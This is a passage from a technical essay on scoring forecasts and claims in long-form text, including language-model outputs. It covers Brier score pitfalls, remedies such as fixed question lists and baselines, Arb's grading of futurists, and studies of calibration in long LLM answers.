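This is twice the 0.25 that anyone could get by answering 0.5 to both, and nearly all of it comes from (e). But three small changes in method give much better scores:

| Change | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.09 + 0.9025)/2 | 0.50 |
| Read the "will" in (e) as 0.7 | (0.09 + 0.49)/2 | 0.29 |
| Split (c) into falls in March, April and May, all of which happened, and give each 0.7 | (3 × 0.09 + 0.9025)/4 | 0.29 |
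| Add eight near-certain truths at 0.99 | (0.09 + 0.9025 + 8 × 0.0001)/10 | 0.10 |

The substantive forecasts, about the crown and the talks, are the same in every row. The second row reflects a real disagreement about what "will" means, so the evaluator should report both scores.

The third row comes from careless splitting. If the writer meant that the crown would fall in every month, 0.7 is the probability that it falls in all three, and each month should get about 0.89, assuming the months are independent. Making this correction improves the score further, to about 0.24, but leaves the main problem, which is that three of the four forecasts are now about the crown. Giving each monthly claim a third of a full forecast's weight brings the score back to roughly 0.5.

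Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes, the writer can produce the result in the fourth row just by adding sentences such as "Norland will still have a central bank in June".

### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

The split of the Brier score introduced earlier can help to explain such changes. In symbols, if group k holds nₖ forecasts at probability pₖ, of which a share oₖ came true, and ō is the share that came true overall, then

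B = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The three terms are calibration error, discrimination and outcome variance. Outcome variance is the uncertainty that comes from the base rate. It equals the score of someone who always predicts the overall frequency of the events.

| Change | Calibration error | Discrimination | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.496 |
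| (e) at 0.7 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.290 |
| (c) in three parts | 0.293 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.293 |
| Eight truths added | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.099 |

The first row shows why this split is misleading for a single short text. Discrimination is at its maximum even though the passage gave the higher probability to the event that didn't happen. When each group holds only one forecast, its observed frequency is always 0 or 1, so the groups look perfectly separated and the whole Brier score is calibration error.

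Calibration error stays too high in larger samples as well. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 50 forecasts spread evenly over ten groups would, on average, show a calibration error of about 0.03 through luck alone. That is twice the 0.016 that Mandel and Barnes measured on 1,514 intelligence forecasts. (Expected calibration error, a common alternative, averages the gaps without squaring them.)

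Filler can distort the split even when there are plenty of forecasts. Suppose Ben, from the earlier example, makes 100 forecasts with the same pattern as before, for a score of 0.16. He then adds 100 safe forecasts at 0.99, of which 99 come true, and his score falls to 0.085. Outcome variance drops from 0.25 to 0.19, which an evaluator might notice, but discrimination also rises from 0.09 to 0.105, so Ben looks better at telling events apart even though he knows no more than before.

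### Scoring a named answer

Some predictions pick one answer out of many, as in "the finance minister will probably lead the talks". Chandak and colleagues grade short answers of this kind with an adapted Brier score, in which higher is better. If the model gives its answer a probability of p, it gets

- −(1 − p)² if the answer is right
- −1 − p² if the answer is wrong

The rule comes from a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. Chandak and colleagues assign a probability of zero to every answer the model didn't name. If the named answer is right, the total is (1 − p)². If it is wrong, the true answer adds 1 and the named answer adds p². They acknowledge that the zeros are technically incorrect, because a model may give other answers some probability.

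To see what the rule rewards, let q be the probability that the forecaster really assigns to the answer. The expected score is

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)(1 + p²) = q² − 1 − (p − q)²

The term (p − q)² disappears only when p equals q, so for any given answer a forecaster does best by reporting their true belief. The remaining term, q² − 1, increases with q, so they do best by naming the most likely answer. Suppose a forecaster gives the finance minister a 60% chance of leading the talks and the central bank governor 30%. Naming the minister at 0.6 has an expected score of −0.64, compared with −0.73 for naming the minister at 0.9 and −0.91 for naming the governor at 0.3.

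Under the ordinary Brier score, a forecaster could get a perfect score by naming someone who certainly won't lead the talks and giving that answer a probability of zero. The extra −1 for wrong answers prevents this.

In their main results, Chandak and colleagues add 1 to every score, so that an answer with a probability of zero scores 0. On a validation set, Qwen3-8B scored −0.009 before training, slightly worse than if it had given every answer a probability of zero. After training on 20,000 free-form questions, it scored 0.086 and got 22.4% of the answers right. A model with the same accuracy that gave every answer a probability of 0.224 would have scored only 0.05, so the trained model's probabilities helped separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

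### When the writer chooses the questions

The proofs for both scores assume that someone else chose the question, but in prose the writer chooses it. An honest forecast of an event with probability q has an expected squared error of q(1 − q), which is 0.21 at 0.7 but only 0.01 at 0.99. Adding a forecast is therefore expected to improve the average whenever q(1 − q) is lower than the average so far. A writer with a Brier score of 0.16 can expect to improve it by adding any honest forecast above 0.8 or below 0.2, and to worsen it by adding an honest 0.7, even if the 0.7 is what readers most need to know.

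Using a total instead of an average doesn't help. If the evaluator adds up squared errors, the best strategy is to predict nothing. If each forecast instead earns 0.25 minus its squared error, an honest forecast of probability q earns (q − 0.5)² on average, so every safe sentence adds almost the maximum of 0.25.

Vague wording can make it worthwhile to sound too confident. Suppose a writer makes 100 loosely worded forecasts, believes each has a probability of 0.8, and is right about 80 of them. The evaluator counts all 80 hits but annuls half of the 20 misses, because the wording allows a reading on which the writer wasn't wrong. Of the 90 forecasts left, 89% came true, so the writer does best by sounding 89% sure. In general, if the evaluator annuls a share a of the misses and none of the hits, the best probability to convey is

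p = q/[q + (1 − q)(1 − a)]

which equals q only if a is zero or the event is certain or impossible. None of this requires an intention to cheat. Training a model to improve the score of its own prose would probably push it towards safe and vague forecasts.

### Limiting the effect of selection

#### A fixed list and penalties for omission

The most thorough remedy is to have the evaluator choose which events to score. Before any model answers a prompt about Norland's economy, the evaluator writes, say, 20 questions about the coming year. Readers then estimate the probability that each text implies for each question. Every model is scored on the same events, so filler and repetition no longer affect the score.

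The drawback of a fixed list of questions is that most texts won't address most of them. Readers may then fill the gaps with their own opinions, which was a problem when Stastny and Lehner's analysts inferred probabilities from intelligence reports. The list also leaves out any forecast that only one text makes, even though that forecast could be the most interesting.

If readers can answer "not addressed", the evaluator has to decide how much to penalize that answer. With a fixed penalty c, a writer gains from honestly forecasting a probability q only if q(1 − q) is less than c. A penalty of 0.16 makes silence the better choice for any probability between 0.2 and 0.8. With a penalty of 0.25, silence is never better, but a text can score worse for leaving out questions its readers didn't care about.

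#### A baseline forecaster

An evaluator can also have someone else forecast the same events and compare the errors. The usual formula is

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the text)/(Brier score of the baseline)

A skill of 0 means the forecasts are no better than the baseline's, and a negative value means they are worse. Suppose the baseline forecaster gives 0.5 to (c) and (e) and 0.99 to each of the eight near-certain truths used as filler. The skill of the Norland passage is −0.985 without the filler and −0.983 with it, so the filler barely changes the score. But comparing against a baseline doesn't correct for the other two changes. Skill rises to −0.16 if (e) gets 0.7, and to −0.17 if the evaluator splits (c).

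A baseline also provides a good penalty for omission. Suppose the evaluator fills each gap with the baseline's probability b. If the writer believes the probability is q, the expected error from omitting the forecast is q(1 − q) + (b − q)². The expected error from stating q is only q(1 − q), which is lower unless q equals b.

#### Difficulty weights

Forecasting tournaments usually adjust scores for question difficulty, according to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023). The simplest adjustment is a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a forecaster's score and the average score on the same question. More complex adjustments use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and people's skill together.

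*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* reports that methods adapted from test theory assessed forecasters' skill better than simpler methods did. ProphetArena's *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* describes metrics for language models that draw partly on psychometrics. But these methods work best when many forecasters answer the same questions, and texts written without a set list of questions seldom share enough predictions.

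People can rate difficulty instead, as long as they do it before the outcome is known. If they rate it afterward, they may find a hit surprising and give it a weight of 2, but give a miss a weight of 1. A writer who thinks an event has a 50% chance would then score best on average by sounding 67% sure.

#### Removing trivial claims

A filter like Core's can remove trivial claims before scoring. For forecasts, triviality should be based on the baseline's probability, not the text's. A rule that dropped every claim with a probability of 0.95 or higher in the text would remove (e), a confident forecast that turned out wrong, and leave the Norland passage with an excellent score of 0.09.

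| Remedy | What it corrects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Filler, repetition, choice of easy topics | Silence, and readers who guess |
| Penalty for omission | Silence on hard questions | Which questions a text should address |
| Baseline forecaster | Filler and easy topics | Splitting, and the reading of "will" |
| Difficulty weights | Easy topics | Vagueness, and hindsight in the ratings |
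| Removing trivial claims | Filler | Choice among the remaining topics |

The best way to compare models seems to be to use a fixed list and fill the gaps with baseline forecasts. The evaluator can still score the forecasts each text contains, but should report those scores separately. None of the remedies in the table makes vague wording precise, so the number of annulled forecasts matters whichever one is used.

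### Arb's alternative: correctness and difficulty

When readers can't agree on a probability, an evaluator can grade how correct a prediction was and how hard it was to make. Arb Research graded Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein this way. Leech (2022) writes in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned the study, describes the method in *The track record of futurists seems fine*:

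1. Collect as much of the writers' non-fiction as possible. Arb found 475 files, about a third of the total.
2. Find the predictions by pattern matching and by hand, and drop any that have nothing to do with technology.
3. Give each one a target year. Most had no clear date, so Arb generally used the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.
4. Grade correctness: 2 for right, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, 0 for wrong.
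5. Rate difficulty from 1 to 5. A 1 was already generally known, a 2 was the expert consensus, a 3 was speculative but followed a trend, a 4 went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and a 5 was prescient, with no trend to go on.

The spreadsheet that Arb published for Clarke also combines the grades into a single number. The entries fit this formula:

score = category weight × log₁₀(years ahead) × correctness × difficulty/10

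The weight is 1 for a prediction about technology alone, 0.66 if it also involves the economy and 0.33 if it involves culture. In 1986, for example, Clarke predicted that by 2019 hospital patients would recover far more quickly. Arb graded this prediction correct, with a difficulty of 3, so it scores 1 × log₁₀(33) × 2 × 3/10 = 0.91. A wrong prediction scores zero however easy it was, so making more predictions can never lower a writer's total.

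Karnofsky relied mainly on simpler counts of predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The percentages in the fourth column leave out the ambiguous cases and near misses, as Karnofsky did, while those in the fifth count them as wrong.

| Writer | Right / wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right | Share right, strict | Difficult predictions (4 or 5), share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
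| Asimov | 23 / 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 / 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 / 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Karnofsky thought Heinlein had done badly and was most impressed by Asimov, whose correct predictions seemed less obvious than Clarke's. For example, Asimov forecast in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. Karnofsky admits that he had no clear benchmark for a good result and that others could judge the same list differently.

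The difficulty ratings are hard to interpret. If they measured how unlikely a prediction was, the difficult ones should have come true less often, but Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on them. The numbers are small enough for this to be chance. Hindsight may also explain it, since the raters knew what had happened and "prescient" is a natural word for a surprising hit.

#### Dan Luu's criticism

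Dan Luu, a software engineer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, argued that Karnofsky had rounded up near misses, which Luu would count as misses. Arb gave near misses and ambiguous cases the same grade, so its counts don't show exactly how much Luu's rule would lower the scores, but the strict column gives the lowest possible result. Asimov's share, for example, would fall from 44% to no lower than 35%.

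Luu also thought that many of the predictions graded right weren't predictions. Some were only claims that something "may well" happen, and others that an existing trend would continue. Arb's own notes partly support this. For example, Clarke wrote in 1986 that "we should start worrying about a higher level of values" in military robots. Arb graded this right and gave it a difficulty of 3, but commented that it was "almost too vague to mean anything".

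Karnofsky had used the results to argue that today's more careful forecasts about AI deserve to be taken seriously. Luu replied that hit rates on vague statements can't support precise forecasts. Besides Kurzweil's 7%, Luu's strict grading gave 3% to Michio Kaku and 10% to Patrick Dixon (listed in Linch (2022), in *Dan Luu*). Luu accepted that the three science fiction writers would still do much better than these forecasters under stricter rules. Luu also warned against crediting a bold forecaster for making difficult predictions when only the dull ones come true, as seemed to be the case with Kurzweil.

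The main reply, *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, argues that Luu loses information by similarly counting Kurzweil's predictions as false if they were graded anything short of "true". If someone in 1960 predicted an unlikely event for 2010 and it happened in 2011, the prediction was wrong, but much less so than one for 1965 that still hasn't come true. A commenter there objected that Luu criticised futurists for being too certain but refused to grade anything they had hedged, then partly withdrew the objection because saying that something "may" happen is less useful for a track record than a confident claim or a probability.

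Zach Stein-Perlman, who hadn't read Luu's article, argued in the discussion under Linch's post that the failures of past futurists should barely change how people judge a careful analysis they can examine themselves. He may be right, but his argument applies equally to past futurists' successes, so it also weakens Karnofsky's use of their record.

Luu's objection to unfalsifiable hits is the most serious, because recounting can't fix it and someone would have to remove them from the list. But the reply is right that a prediction that came true late shouldn't get the same grade as one that failed completely. An evaluator can meet both objections by first screening out statements that nothing could prove wrong, then giving near misses their own grade.

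#### What a hit rate leaves out

Even with those repairs, the rubric can't measure calibration. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists 100 forecasts about technology. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Karnofsky then co-led, reports that eight experts later rated each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" and judged about 45% accurate. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy read the forecasts as expressing 90–95% confidence and concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident. On that reading, their Brier score would be between 0.45 and 0.50. If they had meant only that each development had an even chance, it would be 0.25. Karnofsky suggests treating overconfidence and the ability to make interesting predictions as separate questions. A hit rate with difficulty ratings addresses only the second.

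### Predictions that fail together

One sentence in Clarke's 1986 book *July 20, 2019* lists jobs that the descendants of factory robots will do. Arb scored five of these jobs as separate predictions: undersea exploration, heavy construction, fighting crime, inspecting nuclear plants and keeping people company. It counted all but the last as right. The five predictions aren't independent tests of Clarke's foresight, because they all depended on robots becoming more capable. Many of Clarke's other entries come from the same book.

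Correlation of this kind doesn't change the expected Brier score, but it makes the actual score depend much more on luck. Suppose a text makes ten forecasts at 0.7 that will all come true if Norland avoids a recession and all fail if it doesn't. If the chance of avoiding one is 70%, the expected score is 0.21, the same as for ten unrelated forecasts. But the actual score will be either 0.09 or 0.49. The hit rate will be 100% or 0%, so even a perfectly calibrated writer will look badly calibrated.

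Resampling whole documents, as recommended earlier, takes this into account. For example, if 20 such texts cover 20 different countries and 14 of the countries avoid a recession, the score over all 200 forecasts is 0.21. Resampling individual forecasts gives a 95% interval of about 0.18 to 0.24. Resampling whole texts gives about 0.13 to 0.29, which is the correct interval because there were only 20 separate outcomes. Real forecasts are usually less closely linked. If the errors within each text had a correlation of 0.3, the 200 forecasts would be equivalent to about 54 independent ones, by the same formula that Kohli used for panels of judges.

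Sometimes even the document is too small a unit to resample. If 50 answers all discuss Norland, one surprise there can lower all their scores, so the evaluator should resample countries or events instead. When comparing two models on the same prompts, the evaluator should resample prompts and keep both models' answers to each one together, so that the same surprises affect both models.

### What to disclose

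A Brier score on its own gives a reader almost no way to tell a good forecaster from a cautious writer or a lenient evaluator. A report should also include:

- the models, prompts and dates, and how the evaluator chose the texts
- the number of commitments found, and how many the evaluator scored, annulled, excluded or left pending
- the rules for splitting, for repeated claims and for weighting
- who inferred the probabilities, and how they read an unhedged "will"
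- the score of a baseline on the same predictions
- the range of scores under other reasonable labels, and an interval from resampling documents or events
- the full list of predictions, with the original wording, criteria, probabilities and outcomes, so that other people can rescore them

For the Norland passage, most of this fits in a few lines:

> We assessed one answer, written on 10 February 2026, which contains six commitments. Two are statements of fact, one true and one false. The other four are forecasts. We scored two, annulled one as too vague, and excluded one because it had no agreed meaning. The Brier score is 0.50 if we read the "will" in (e) as a probability of 0.95, or 0.29 if we read it as 0.7. A baseline that assigns 0.5 to both forecasts scores 0.25. Two forecasts are too few to give an interval or estimate calibration.

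## What experiments show about calibration in long-form answers

Researchers have estimated calibration by collecting thousands of statements from long answers and comparing the model's confidence in each statement with whether it was true. Nearly all of the statements were about facts that someone could already check. Researchers don't all measure the same kind of confidence.

Suppose someone asks a model about Norland's currency 20 times, and it predicts in 14 of its answers that the crown will fall. Its sampled confidence is then 70%. (Researchers can also look inside the model at the probabilities it gave to the tokens, or pieces of words, that it wrote.) When asked for a probability, the model writes 80%, which is its stated confidence. In the answer that a user reads, the model writes only that the crown "will fall", and the user takes this to mean 90%. That is an implied probability,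 supplied here by a human reader. If forecasts like this come true 80% of the time, the stated confidence is well calibrated, but a user who sees only the prose will be overconfident.

### Expected calibration error

Most of these experiments report the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the claims into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of true claims in each bin. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims:

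ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |oₖ − pₖ|

Here bin k holds nₖ of the N claims, pₖ is the average confidence in those nₖ claims, and oₖ is the share of them that are true. A lower ECE is better, and an ECE of 0.1 means that a bin's average confidence differs from its share of true claims by 10 percentage points on average.

Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to 50 claims, of which 40 are true, and 0.8 to another 50, of which 30 are true. Its confidence is off by 20 points in each group, so the ECE is 0.2 if the groups fall into separate bins. But if one bin covers everything above 0.5, the average confidence and the share of true claims are both 0.7, and the ECE is 0. Narrow bins each hold few claims, so chance alone makes the error look too large, as it does in the Brier score's calibration term.

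The choice of claims matters just as much. If a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to each of 100 claims and 70 are true, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2. Adding 300 obvious truths at a confidence of 1 lowers the ECE to 0.05, although the model is as overconfident as before about the claims a reader might doubt.

A model can also get a low ECE by giving every claim about the same confidence. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, warn that training a model to follow instructions often narrows the range of its token probabilities. If that narrow range is close to the model's average accuracy, the ECE is low, but the probabilities are useless for deciding which answers to trust.

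For this reason, many studies also report a measure of discrimination called AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

One method can have a much lower ECE than another and still do worse on AUROC and the Brier score. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) reports that its claim-based method had an ECE of 0.006 for GPT-4o on trivia questions, compared with 0.090 for a simpler method based on token probabilities. The simpler method did better on both AUROC (0.765 against 0.623) and the Brier score (0.163 against 0.208).

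### Training models to write a number beside each statement

A long answer is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. *Calibrating Long-form Generations From Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the correctness of a whole answer as a range of scores. Much of the later work instead attaches a confidence to each part of the answer.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 to every sentence. They chose whole sentences partly to avoid the extra step of extracting claims. In one version of the training, the model writes several answers to each question, and a second model checks every sentence against evidence and gives it a factuality score. The reward for a sentence depends on

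f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)

where f is the factuality score and c is the stated confidence, both rescaled to between 0 and 1. The logarithm makes confident errors expensive. Raising the confidence in a false sentence from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the penalty by 43%, compared with 27% under the Brier score. A false sentence costs little if the model gives it a low score, though other parts of the reward encourage informative answers.

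The other version does all the checking in advance. Zhang and colleagues make two copies of each answer, one with the factuality scores as its confidence scores and one with random wrong scores, and train the model to prefer the first.

The models were tested on answers they wrote themselves and on fixed texts. The fixed texts allow a fairer comparison because every model rates the same sentences, so none can do better by writing easier ones. Across three sets of questions, the trained models were better calibrated than earlier methods and about 20 times faster than methods that compare repeated answers.

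One drawback of letting f take values between 0 and 1 is that a score of 5 can reflect either uncertainty about whether a sentence is true or an estimate that half of it is true. A sentence that joins a solid fact about interest rates to a doubtful forecast about importers gets one score for both.

CURE, which Liu and Wang (2026) describe in *Think Through Uncertainty*, avoids this by having the model write a list of separate claims with a probability for each. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in three stages:

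1. Format. The model learns from examples to reason about a question and then list its claims. VeriScore checks the claims in these examples, and another model adjusts the stated confidences to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Further training rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning.
2. Calibration. The model sees pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidences, and learns to prefer the output whose confidences fit the evidence.
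3. Factual precision. The model earns 0.4 for each true claim and loses 0.6 for each false one, so a claim is worth adding only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. This stage leaves the confidence numbers out of the reward.

Once the model is trained, a program can drop every claim below a chosen confidence, and the model writes its answer from the rest.

CURE improved factual precision, which rose from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies, but its effect on calibration was mixed. On FactBench, a set of more varied questions, ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.136 and AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667. On biographies, ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.189 and AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676. Liu and Wang point out that the original model gave uniformly low confidences to biographical claims, which suited its low precision. That could explain the original model's better ECE on biographies, but not its slightly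 better AUROC.

Liu and Wang also tried to reward precision and calibration in a single stage. The model learned to give confidences above 0.9 about 95% of the time. In the setting with the most sampled answers per question, its ECE on FactBench was 0.154, not much worse than CURE's 0.136, because 84% of its claims were true. The difference in AUROC was clearer, at 0.620 against CURE's 0.667.

Confidence scores beside individual statements help a reader see which ones to doubt, but they don't measure what the reader learns from the whole answer. Someone who reads that the crown "will fall (6/10)" may remember "will fall" and forget the number. Readers also draw conclusions that no sentence states, and those conclusions have no scores.

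### Testing a reader's forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, started from the reader. The term "linguistic calibration" already existed for single claims, and they extended it to long texts. By their definition, a model is linguistically calibrated if its text enables a reader to make calibrated forecasts about related questions. A "forecast" here is a set of probabilities for the possible answers, even if the question is about the past. The procedure is as follows:

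1. Take a question with a known answer, such as which bank issued Norland's first banknotes.
2. Ask the model for a paragraph on the subject.
3. Give the paragraph and the question to a reader, who assigns a probability to each possible answer.
4. Score the reader by the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. This score is proper, like the Brier score.

Band and colleagues also used the procedure to train Llama 2 7B. They first had it write many paragraphs on each topic, and had another model merge these into one paragraph that expressed how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one bank and 5% another, the merged paragraph would give those figures or express them in words. They then trained Llama to write such paragraphs directly, and trained it further with the reader's score as its reward. In tests with human and simulated readers, it was better calibrated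 than models trained only for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions, and to biographies, which weren't part of the training.

This approach accounts for hedges, emphasis, contradictions and anything else that affects a reader, and it needs no extractor. But it covers only the questions that someone asks, so a paragraph may contain several false claims that never lower its score. We also can't tell from the score which sentence misled the reader. The score depends on the reader too. An expert might make excellent forecasts after reading a useless paragraph, which was Mandel's objection to inferring probabilities from intelligence reports. Asking similar readers for forecasts without the text would show how much the text contributed.

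Later work has taken up parts of this idea. Zhang and colleagues describe LoGU, a 2025 method that trains models to flag uncertain claims in words. For their own method, LoVeC, they chose numbers because programs can process them more easily. Tao and colleagues collected human ratings of how confident a sentence sounds, and Yeh and colleagues built a panel of models to measure the same thing. Neither measure tests whether a whole text leads its readers to good forecasts.

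### Comparing repeated answers

Sampled confidence requires extra answers but no training. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared many ways of computing it in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. They had five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respond 11 times to each of 900 prompts, 500 asking for biographies and 400 for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves or mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the claims from one answer to each prompt and checked them against Wikipedia.

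The simplest good method scores each claim by the average probability that each of the other ten answers implies it. Its AUROC was the highest, or within 0.01 of the highest, in all ten combinations of model and question set. The top AUROC in each combination was between 0.67 and 0.80, and using more than five extra answers barely improved results. Such scores are useful for filtering claims. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the half of the claims with the lowest confidence scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, factual precision rose from 72% to about 90%.

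The scores were less reliable as probabilities. Few methods had an ECE below 0.1, and the results depended heavily on whether the unit was a claim or a sentence. The table gives results for three methods on the biographies, averaged over the five models. The second method turns each unit into one or two questions, has the model answer them repeatedly, and counts identical answers.

| Source of confidence | ECE, claims | ECE, sentences | AUROC, claims | AUROC, sentences |
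|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other answers imply the unit | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Identical answers to questions about the unit | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Number the model states | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

On average, 72% of the claims were true but only 44% of the sentences, because one error is enough to make a sentence false. The models' stated confidences apparently didn't account for this. The question method seems to have given low scores to both claims and sentences, which matched the accuracy of sentences better. Its AUROC was nearly the same for both, so its much lower ECE for sentences doesn't mean it was much better at spotting errors in them.

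Two of the researchers also audited the extraction by reading 410 claims from 15 answers. All but one (99.8%) were faithful to the answer, 13 (3.2%) didn't make sense alone, and only three claims were missing. This is reassuring about the extractor, but another faithful extractor might give a different ECE. Sentences copied word for word are also faithful, and the table shows how much the ECE can differ between claims and sentences.

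### Tasks with known answers

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) presents SALT, a benchmark of tasks with exactly one correct answer, such as multiplying matrices, writing the complement of a DNA sequence, or listing all the colors in a passage in order. A program splits the answer at commas or spaces and compares each item with the correct one, so scoring requires neither extraction nor fact-checking. The main results cover about 55,000 items and more than 50 models.

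The models' raw confidence became less reliable as an answer went on. When Amit and colleagues used the average token probability of each item as its confidence, ECE rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to above 0.5 near the end. Accuracy fell over the same stretch, but the token probabilities evidently didn't fall enough to match.

A simple correction removed the rise. Amit and colleagues grouped some of the items by confidence, found the share of correct items in each group, and used these shares as the confidences for the remaining items. After this correction, ECE was high at the start of an answer but soon dropped and stayed much lower for most of the rest. The raw probabilities therefore contained useful information, but converting them required known answers to the same kind of task. The correction also made AUROC worse.

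To find out why accuracy fell, Amit and colleagues edited the earlier items in the models' DNA answers and had the models write the next item again. Adding errors lowered the next item's accuracy at least twice as much as correcting errors raised it. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer when the share of earlier errors stayed the same, but nearly all of that drop came within about the first 67 items.

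Part of the decline may come from SALT's scoring, which compares items by position. If a model skips the third item, SALT may mark every later item wrong even if the rest of the list is correct. Measured accuracy rose when Amit and colleagues lined up matching items before scoring. Ordinary prose has no fixed order, so its calibration may not worsen as much over a long answer.

Known answers are valuable because wrong labels distort measurements of calibration. Amit and colleagues calculate that if 10% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect AUROC of 1 will appear to be 0.9.

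A small test on biographies shows how much grading errors can affect measured calibration. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had a DeepSeek model write 100 claims about 20 people and state its confidence in each. Claude Sonnet 5 compared the claims with Wikipedia and marked 20 as contradicted, but the researchers checked by hand and overturned 15 of those labels. The final labels were 83 supported claims, 5 contradicted and 12 that the articles couldn't settle. Of the 88 settled claims, 94% were true, slightly above their average confidence of 91%. Under the original labels, the share would have been between 77% and 80%, and the model would have looked overconfident.

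### Which results depend on the extractor

Confidence can separate true statements from false ones better than chance, but far from perfectly. This held for every kind of unit tested: the claims that Gemini extracted for Bouchard and colleagues, the claims that VeriScore extracted from the output of Liu and Wang's original model, CURE's own lists, and whole sentences. These tests used different models and methods, so they aren't a controlled comparison of extractors.

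Both the size of the ECE and the ranking of methods by ECE clearly depend on the unit, so an ECE from one extractor shouldn't be a benchmark for results from another.

CURE hasn't been compared fairly with the original model, because Liu and Wang used VeriScore to extract the original model's claims but scored CURE on the claims it listed itself. Some of CURE's gain could come from writing claims of a different size. A fairer test would run VeriScore on the finished answers from both models. Comparisons between CURE's training stages are more convincing, because the model lists its own claims at every stage. On FactBench, AUROC rose from 0.563 after the initial examples to 0.667 at the end of training.

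Bouchard and colleagues compared claims with sentences but tried only one claim extractor, and they list this as a limitation. Other extractors might change how their methods rank. SALT's results don't depend on an extractor, but they may not hold for ordinary prose.

### Comparison with short answers

Models can be very well calibrated on short factual questions. Meyer and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet 5 to answer 99 trivia questions and state their confidence in each answer. The ECEs were 0.029 and 0.048. The AUROCs were 0.956 and 0.937, above the 0.67 to 0.80 that Bouchard and colleagues found for claims in long answers. The two studies used different models and methods, and each model in the trivia study made fewer than ten errors, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

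Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 long responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models and checked only the final answers. How often a model reached the same final answer was a well-calibrated measure of confidence. The other three methods, which used token probabilities or the model's assessment of its own answer, were not well calibrated.

But agreement shows only that a model is consistent. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three further attempts, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight. Abbasli and colleagues' method had an ECE for GPT-4o of 0.006 on ordinary trivia but 0.412 on questions designed around common misconceptions. Those misconceptions may explain part of the difference, but so may the method's use of agreement for the first set and stated confidence for the second.

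The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses a simpler measure on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm takes the questions that a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. In autumn 2026, this guessing rate differed widely between leading models.

A model with a lower guessing rate isn't necessarily right more often when it answers. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on five of the other ten has a guessing rate of 50%, but only 5% of its answers are wrong. A model that answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on six of the other 60 has a guessing rate of only 10%, but 13% of its answers are wrong. The rate also doesn't measure calibration, since a model could guess every time and accurately label each guess as 20% likely to be right.

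Long answers have no obvious equivalent of declining to answer a question. A model that doesn't know when Norland's central bank opened can write about something else, and an extractor will find no claim about the date to record. Counting such omissions would again require a fixed list of questions.

### From facts to forecasts

All these experiments used answers that someone could already check, and Meyer and colleagues excluded claims whose truth changes over time, so several of the results may not carry over to forecasts.

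A better-informed model could be sure of every date in a biography, but even a forecaster who knows everything available today may be right to say 70%. This limits how high AUROC can go for forecasts. The forecaster Ben, from the earlier example, gives half of the events 0.8 and half 0.2, and is perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.80. If those are the events' real chances, no forecaster could expect a higher AUROC, whereas a model with an AUROC of 0.80 on biographies could still improve a lot.

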